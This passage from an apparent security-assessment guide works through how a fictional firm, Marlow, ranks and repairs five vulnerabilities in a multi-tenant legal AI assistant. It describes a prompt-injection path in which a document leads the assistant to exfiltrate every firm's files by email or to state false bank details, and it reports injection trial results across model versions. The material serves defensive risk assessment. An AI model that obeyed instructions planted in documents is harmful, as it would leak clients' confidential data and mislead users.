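- Injection: 8.4 + 0.485 × 1.6 = 9.2, critical

Applying AIVSS to the other three would be a mistake. It would raise the cache's score from 2.3 to 6.0, even though the assistant's ability to send email does not make a timing leak at the provider any worse.

### What Marlow fixes first

The adjusted CVSS scores separate the cache from the other four findings and put the toolkit ahead. The remaining three score within 0.1 of one another, so Marlow ranks them by who could carry out each attack, what the attacker would gain, and how long the repair would take.

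| Priority | Finding | Main reason | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Injection | Any outsider who can get a document to a client firm can try it, as often as they like | The application restricts email to the user's own firm and adds the firm's name to every search |
| 2 | Toolkit | The attack works every time and exposes all firms on the server, but needs a way to supply an image | Upgrade to 1.19.1; refuse the firms' images until then |
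| 3 | Identity | It lets an intruder in the assistant's code reach every firm's data, plus backups | Replace it with an identity that can read only what the assistant needs |
| 4 | Gateway | It needs a key, and Marlow can cancel the stolen credential | Upgrade to 1.88.6 or 1.96.2, replace the provider key, delete the uploaded copies |
| 5 | Cache | It confirms guesses and needs favourable conditions | Make the gateway start every prompt with a code for the firm |

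The toolkit vulnerability ranks second despite having the highest score, because only two of the six firms supply images, their staff have contracts with Marlow, and Marlow can close the route today by refusing new images. It can't refuse documents in the same way, because the assistant's purpose is to read documents from strangers. Some assessors would dispute this order, since the toolkit exploit is public and perfectly reliable, whereas the injection might fail. If the two firms built their images from whatever they found on public sites, the toolkit vulnerability should rank first.

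Marlow has to upgrade both components past the versions that fixed the flaws it found, because toolkit 1.17.8 and LiteLLM 1.83.9 each still have a later flaw.

The cache repair has almost no downside. If the gateway always adds the calling firm's code to the front of each prompt, no firm's prompt can match another's, and the provider can still reuse work within each firm. The repair is worth making before launch despite the score of 1.3, because the two law firms on opposite sides of a dispute might try to guess each other's prompts.

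Marlow makes the first four repairs a condition of launch and retests each one, using the scripted model for the email and search rules. It keeps the injection filter but does not count it as a repair. It also does not rely on asking the user to approve each email, since an employee who approves thirty a day will soon stop reading them. Where human oversight serves as a control, ETSI requires technical measures to support it, and a list of permitted recipients is one.

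An injected document can still make the assistant give a wrong answer, such as a false bank account number for a supplier. ETSI requires a developer to tell the system's operators about threats it cannot resolve, and the operators to tell the users. Marlow is both developer and operator, so it writes to the client firms and advises their staff to confirm payment details by telephone. A named director signs a decision to accept the remaining risk and review it on a set date.

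The client firms may ask for proof of all this, but a certificate can cover less than its name suggests. The Cloud Security Alliance compared its matrix with AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents, and found that 42% of the matrix's objectives had no counterpart in AIUC-1. Of those 104 gaps, 97 are ordinary infrastructure controls, such as physical security and business continuity, which AIUC-1 deliberately leaves to general standards like ISO 27001. A client firm that cares about backups should therefore ask for both kinds of certificate.

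### Changing one fact

Suppose Marlow gives each firm its own GPU servers. The toolkit's flaw remains, but an attacker who escapes from a container can reach only their own firm's work. Marlow therefore rates the damage to subsequent systems as none. The base score falls from 9.3 to 8.5, and the score with exploit maturity included falls from 8.5 to 7.1. The four leading findings now score between 7.0 and 7.1.

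Alternatively, suppose Marlow keeps the shared servers but removes the email tool, and the assistant's answers appear as plain text, without links or images that could carry data out. An injected document can then only mislead the reader. The injection's base score falls from 8.4 to 5.3, and its adjusted score falls from 7.1 to 2.1.

| Priority | As designed | Dedicated GPU servers | No email tool |
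|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Injection | Injection | Toolkit |
| 2 | Toolkit | Identity | Gateway |
| 3 | Identity | Gateway | Identity |
| 4 | Gateway | Toolkit | Injection |
| 5 | Cache | Cache | Cache |

With dedicated servers, the toolkit drops to fourth place, but only if the servers carry no credentials for the rest of the cluster. Wiz's researchers found such credentials on the host at DigitalOcean, and separate hardware would not have stopped an attacker from using them.

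Removing the email tool moves the identity below the gateway in the ranking, although the identity itself is unchanged and both still score 7.0. Before, an outsider could exploit the identity through an injected document that made the assistant search every firm's files and email out the results. Now an attacker needs a developer's login. Rating each finding separately would not show this drop.

Under SSVC, the toolkit stays at Attend unless Marlow decides that one firm's data is of medium importance, which would make it Track*. The injection also stays at Attend because it remains automatable in an important system. Its AIVSS score correctly falls from 9.2 to 6.9, because the assistant has no tools or actions of its own, which lowers its factor sum to 3.5.

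A score of 2.1 is too low for an assistant that lawyers rely on, and a rating of Attend is arguably too high. Marlow ranks the finding fourth, above the cache finding, because a false bank account number could cost a client more than a guess confirmed through the cache.

Removing the email tool would be the easiest fix, but the client firms asked for that feature. Limiting recipients to the user's own firm keeps most of its usefulness and removes most of the danger, because a stolen document would go only to colleagues.

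### After a model or permission change

Six months after launch, the provider announces that it will retire the model Marlow uses. ETSI recommends that developers treat a major update as a new version and test it again, and it requires them to re-run evaluations on any released model they intend to use. It also requires the operator to tell users before the model changes. Marlow can do all of this only if it controls when the model changes, so it fixes the model's version in its settings instead of accepting automatic updates.

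Marlow repeats the injection test on the new model, and three of 300 trials succeed, compared with none of 300 on the old model. This is only weak evidence that the new model is less resistant, because if the two were equally resistant, all three successes would still fall on the new model about one time in eight. Marlow needs many more trials to compare the models, but it can already decide to keep the restriction on email, because one success is enough to justify it.

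The scripted tests need repeating when somebody changes the application, its tools or its permissions, but not for a new model, because the script simulates the worst behaviour of any model.

Permission changes are easier to miss than model changes. Suppose a developer gives the assistant's identity write access to every bucket so that it can file summaries in the firms' folders. A vulnerability scan would not report this, because no software has changed. But an intruder in the assistant could now alter client documents and backups as well as read them. Rating integrity damage High in both parts of the vector raises the identity's base score from 8.3 to 9.3, and its adjusted score from 7.0 to 8.4. It would become the most urgent finding on the list, apart from an unrepaired toolkit.

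ETSI requires threat modelling to cover the risks of each new setting or configuration option. Marlow applies this by listing which changes require a reassessment and how much of the assessment must be repeated for each.

| Change | What Marlow repeats |
|---|---|
| New model or model version | Injection trials, with freshly written documents |
| New tool for the assistant | Trust boundaries, scripted tests, AIVSS factors, all ratings that involve the assistant |
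| Wider permissions for any identity | The identity's vector and every attack path through it |
| New client firm | Data grades, separation tests in the store, cluster and cache |
| New source of documents or container images | Threat list, and the priority of the injection or the toolkit |
| New attack reports or a KEV listing | Exploit maturity, SSVC outcome and deadline |

The owner of each finding also records the fact its priority depends on. The toolkit's priority depends on only two firms being able to supply images. When the sales team offers the classifier feature to a third firm, Marlow knows from the record to recheck the toolkit version before agreeing.
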